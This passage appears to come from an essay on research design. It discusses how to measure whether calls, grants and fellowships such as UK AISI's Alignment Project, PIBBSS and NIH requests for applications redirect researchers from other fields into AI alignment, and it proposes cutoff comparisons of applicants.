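| Main scale | Proportional, with absolute figures also reported | AI research tends to grow by a percentage of itself |
| Placebo tests | A false date of January 2024, and each comparison discipline as a false recipient | Show whether law was already moving differently |

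In political science and the other comparison disciplines, a relevant degree would replace the law degree, and the count would cover all alignment work, because counting only legal alignment would give totals close to zero. The plan should also apply this broad count to law as a check, since using a narrow definition for law and a broad one for the other disciplines could by itself produce a difference.

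The baseline matters because some legal scholars were already doing this work. In their agenda, Kolt and colleagues thank the participants in a first roundtable on AI safety law at the University of Alabama. Those participants may have started projects before the agenda came out, so the researcher should report the results with and without the participants.

A third comparison, with legal scholars' other AI papers, would need special care. Kolt and colleagues separate legal alignment, which concerns how AI systems themselves behave, from the regulation of the companies and people who build and use them. They think regulation has attracted at least as much attention from lawyers as the internet did in its early years. New laws in California, New York and the European Union will prompt many more papers about it. Alignment's share of legal AI research could therefore fall even if the agenda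 drew many scholars to alignment.

The plan could also test for an effect on content by naming a specific question in advance. Kolt and colleagues ask, for example, which country's law an AI agent should follow when its developer, servers and user are in different places. A researcher could count how often legal scholars wrote about that choice as a problem of AI design before 2026 and from 2027 to 2029. If those papers became common while work on other problems in AI design continued at its earlier pace, the agenda would be a plausible cause, and the researcher could then ask the scholars where they got the idea.

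## Separating an appeal from the money and jobs attached to it

Some appeals come with money or jobs as well as an argument. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists when it published the 2019 call, and UK AISI offered grants alongside its 2025 questions for economists. If economists publish more alignment papers after 2025, they may have found the questions persuasive, or they may have needed a grant and written about whatever it funded.

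A test should treat the argument, the grant call and the job opening as separate causes, because they can affect different people at different times.

| Cause | Who it can affect | When the first papers could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Published argument | Anyone who reads it or hears about it | One project's length after publication |
| Grant call | Anyone eligible, including applicants who don't win | One project's length after the call opens |
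| Grant award | Winners and the people they hire | One project's length after the money arrives |
| Job opening | The people hired | One project's length after they start work |

Dates can rule out some causes. Siegmann's agenda for economists appeared in August 2023, and UK AISI opened its fund on 30 July 2025. An economist who started an alignment project between those dates may have been responding to Siegmann, to Korinek or to ChatGPT, but not to the fund. For projects started later, it is more useful to check who sought funding. Work on one of UK AISI's questions by an economist who didn't apply for a grant is better evidence that the text had an effect than work by one who did.

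Even perfectly separating an appeal from its funding may not give a single figure for the effect of each, because the two can strengthen each other. Suppose an appeal alone would produce 2 papers, a grant scheme with no stated topic would produce 3, and the two together would produce 12. The appeal then adds 2 papers without the grants and 9 with them. A researcher who reports the appeal's effect has to say which comparison they made.

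### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Medical research has much better data on this than alignment does. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied requests for applications from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which resemble appeals with money attached. Scientists seeking NIH grants usually propose their own topics. In a request for applications, the NIH instead sets aside money, about $2–3 million in the cases Myers studied, for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

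The NIH doesn't seem to choose these topics because scientists are already moving toward them. Staff told Myers that Congress influences some requests, but that they write many to fill gaps where the NIH has no active grants. Scientists may find such topics less attractive, so part of the price Myers estimated could be compensation for working on an unpopular topic.

Myers formed about 20 million pairs of scientists and requests, and measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the request. The measure counts shared topics and gives more weight to rare ones. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. In one version of the analysis, a request one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of applying by about 17.5 in 10,000. One standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000.

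Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Most of the response therefore came from people already working on nearly the same thing.

A standard deviation is a small step here. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. A typical next project might be a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, and a project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work might be a dengue vaccine trial, also on monkeys. The scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to choose the typical project over the closer one.

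In a later article for the London School of Economics, Myers estimated that it would take roughly $4 million to get an average scientist to change their research by 30%, far more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. Yet he also found that changes of this size were common among applicants. Those who moved for less presumably had other reasons to want the new topic, and a good argument could be one of them.

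Myers also checked whether winning a grant changed what scientists later published. Winners and losers normally differ in quality, so he compared proposals of similar quality that had different chances of being funded. Their chances differed because NIH panels judge proposals by scientific subject, but the proposals then compete for the budgets of institutes devoted to particular diseases, and some institutes have less money in a given year. Winners of targeted grants published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the request. Both effects faded after four to five years.

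### What this predicts for an appeal without money

If alignment appeals work like NIH requests, most of the people who respond will already work close to the subject. For the 2019 call, they would be mostly psychologists who studied how people weigh arguments or take advice from machines. The early experiments with human judges fit this pattern, since they came mostly from people already near AI research. The appeals would also have little effect, because the researchers closest to a topic are the most likely to take it up without being asked.

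The number of researchers who respond should also be small. At the NIH's average rate, a hypothetical discipline of 50,000 researchers would produce about 27 applicants, even with millions of dollars on offer. An appeal without money would probably attract fewer, too few to detect reliably by comparing disciplines.

I wouldn't apply the $4 million figure to psychologists or economists. Biomedical scientists often need individual pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, while an economic theorist can change topic without any equipment. The theorist still has to learn a new literature and risk a slower career, but nobody has estimated the dollar value of those burdens for a move into alignment. Doctoral students have put less work into a topic, so changing it should be easier for them.

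It is also hard to infer from the fading how long an appeal's effect would last. A scientist who changed topic for a grant has an obvious reason to change back when it ends, whereas one convinced by an argument might stay longer, or might never find the money to start.

Every request in the study offered money, so the results can't show what effect a request without money would have had. The NIH also issues announcements that invite certain kinds of research but set aside no funds. Myers excluded them because their formats vary widely and many concern conferences or training. Comparing the research-focused announcements with funded requests on similar topics would roughly measure how much the money adds to a request's effect.

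### Applicants who didn't win

Grant calls may also change the work of people who never receive the money. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, followed applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which issues calls on chosen topics in science, engineering and medicine. Applicants' papers moved closer to the wording of the call than papers by similar scientists who hadn't applied. The papers of winners and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate.

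The foundation issued 21 such calls between 2011 and 2018, received 1,234 applications and funded 152, according to the working paper, Mancuso and Broström's *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023). They used software to compare the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of scientists' papers from five years before the call to five years after. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar careers and whose earlier papers were about as similar to the call.

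| Comparison | Extra movement toward the call, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016, not statistically significant |

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application gives scientists new ideas and contacts, which they then pursue with other funding. If so, a call can work partly as an appeal. But the rejected applicants applied in the hope of money, so the result doesn't show that a text with no grant behind it would have influenced them. Some may have planned to change direction before the call appeared, and matching on published papers can't detect such plans. The 2026 article says it has not definitively separated the effect of the grants from the way scientists were selected.

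The Swedish result also conflicts with Myers's finding that winners moved closer to the topic than losers. Mancuso and Broström point out that Myers studied a different funder and field, and used a different measure of similarity. I think the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that alignment grants redirect the people who win them.

Grants also don't necessarily produce many more papers. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication.

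### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the largest funded call to other disciplines discussed here. UK AISI launched it with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

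UK AISI divided the agenda into questions for particular disciplines and advised readers to skip to their own. *Our priority research areas* explains that UK AISI wanted strong researchers from many fields. The appeal and the money therefore reached economists and cognitive scientists at almost the same time, so a test based on dates can't separate their effects.

By the time UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives these figures for the first round:

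| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted | 101 |
| Funded | 60 |

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The funded projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but the announcement doesn't give the number of applications or awards for each discipline. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether economists responded more than psychologists, or whether most applicants were computer scientists.

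One award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and their colleagues, who are studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems, and how a system's behaviour might change if its designers control what it remembers. Bergemann is also an author of one of the recent theory papers on misaligned AI that Pinter and the guide for economists cite. The fund's call or award might have prompted that paper, but only if no draft existed before July 2025.

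The awards are too recent for a fair count of the papers they produced. UK AISI had expected to open another round in summer 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, is connected to both this programme and the 2019 call. When the fund launched, Transformer quoted him as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough". This suggests he supported the fund, but not that he chose the disciplines or the winners. UK AISI lists seven expert advisers, including Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, but Irving isn't one of them.

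Irving's position still complicates the test. If a psychologist wins a grant to study human judges, the 2019 paper, the 2025 agenda and the money could all have contributed, and Irving had some part in each. The 2019 paper may have had little direct influence on psychologists, while the same ideas reached them six years later through an institution that could fund research. A count of papers from 2019 to 2022 would miss that later influence. A longer count would include it but couldn't separate it from the effect of the money.

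### PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety for about three months and usually pairs them with a mentor. The fellowship combines an appeal, a small amount of money and personal contact.

In 2022, its first year, PIBBSS took 20 fellows and paid them $3,000 a month. About five came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and the study of complex systems, three from biology and two from economics. The organisers believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. They also said they had done poorly at attracting legal and political theorists and some kinds of economist.

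The 2023 programme had 18 fellows. Nora and Dusan, who ran it, reported more lasting career changes than in 2022, but again found it easier to engage neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and similar researchers than people who study social systems. Not all the projects count as alignment work. One fellow, Gabriel Weil, published a proposal to make AI developers legally liable for catastrophic risks, which is more about regulating companies than designing AI systems.

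In 2024, PIBBSS listed 12 projects. One fellow moved from biomedical research to studying the internal workings of language models, and another got a research job offer as a direct result of the fellowship. By mid-2026, PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni, some of whom had gone on to Anthropic, Google, UK AISI or universities. It was also recruiting about 20 more people for a programme in Cape Town.

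If the organisers are right about 2022, a stipend of $9,000, plus travel, accommodation and mentoring, changed what more than half of the fellows knew or did. That is far less than Myers's $4 million. Much of the difference probably comes from who applied. Fellows volunteered for a short trial of a new subject, and many were early in their careers, while Myers estimated what it would take to move an average established scientist. The organisers were also judging their own programme and had no comparison group. Some fellows might have moved into AI safety anyway, especially in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT had made the subject far more prominent.

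PrincInt advertised its 2026 summer fellowship in the same post as a research job paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. A mathematician who read that post and later published on AI safety might have been responding to the research idea, the fellowship or the salary.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The strongest available way to measure the effect of an award is to compare applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. Reviewers can't judge proposals perfectly, so two proposals with nearly the same score should come from similar researchers, and small differences in the reviewers' opinions decide which one gets the money. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design:

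effect of the award = later alignment papers just above the cutoff − later alignment papers just below it

A researcher would need UK AISI's reviewer scores for both funded and rejected proposals. They would then collect the publications of both groups of applicants for several years before and after the decision, and have readers identify the alignment papers without knowing who was funded. Myers's results suggest following the applicants for at least five years after the award, since an early difference might disappear.

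The Alignment Project has two possible cutoffs for comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants. One is the final stage, where 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals won. All 101 applicants had already worked with UK AISI's team on their plans. If that help led unsuccessful applicants to publish on alignment, the comparison would understate the programme's total effect.

More people can be compared at the earlier cutoff, between the 101 shortlisted proposals and the 700 or so that UK AISI rejected first. UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the results of this stage. Such quick screening probably left a good deal to chance, which would make applicants near the cutoff more alike. But applicants who passed received only help with their proposals and a roughly 59% chance of a grant, so this comparison would measure the combined effect of the two instead of the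 effect of a grant alone.

Few applicants at the final stage are near the cutoff, which makes an effect hard to detect. Suppose the researcher compares the 20 winners and 20 losers nearest the cutoff, and the losers publish an average of two alignment papers each over the following years. If the grant raised the winners' average to three, and papers appeared independently, the test would detect this 50% increase only about half the time. Using all 60 winners and all 41 losers would raise the chance of detection to nearly 90%, but the best winners and the weakest losers would no longer be similar.

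Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere. If many did, they could publish as often as winners even though funding mattered a great deal. PIBBSS could run the same comparison with its applicants, but it selects fellows through several interviews and matches them with mentors, so it may have no single score with a cutoff.

### What made them apply

A cutoff comparison includes only people who applied, so it can show what the award did but not why they responded to the call. If winners and losers both published three alignment papers, the agenda might have persuaded all of them, or they might all have written those papers anyway. In Sweden, winners and losers shifted by similar amounts, and only the separate comparison with non-applicants suggested that the calls had an effect.

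Applicants' publication records would help a little in identifying new recruits. Anyone who had published on alignment before July 2025 was already in the field, but an economist whose first AI project was the one in the application might have been a new recruit. The six-week application period left newcomers little time to learn the subject, so it favoured people who already had an idea.

UK AISI's agenda can be used to study the effect of the text while holding the money roughly constant, because researchers in every discipline could apply to the same fund but some sections are much more detailed than others. UK AISI says these differences mostly reflect where it and its collaborators had worked, and shouldn't be read as a ranking of importance. If disciplines with detailed sections produced more applications from newcomers than similar disciplines with thin ones, the detail may have helped.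 UK AISI's collaborators probably also had more contacts in the disciplines with detailed sections, so a study would need to exclude applicants who already knew them.

Applications for UK AISI's first round of grants have closed, but economists can still read its research questions. If economists who never applied start projects on those questions in 2026 and 2027, the first round's grants can't be paying for them, though some of the economists may be hoping for a grant in the next round.
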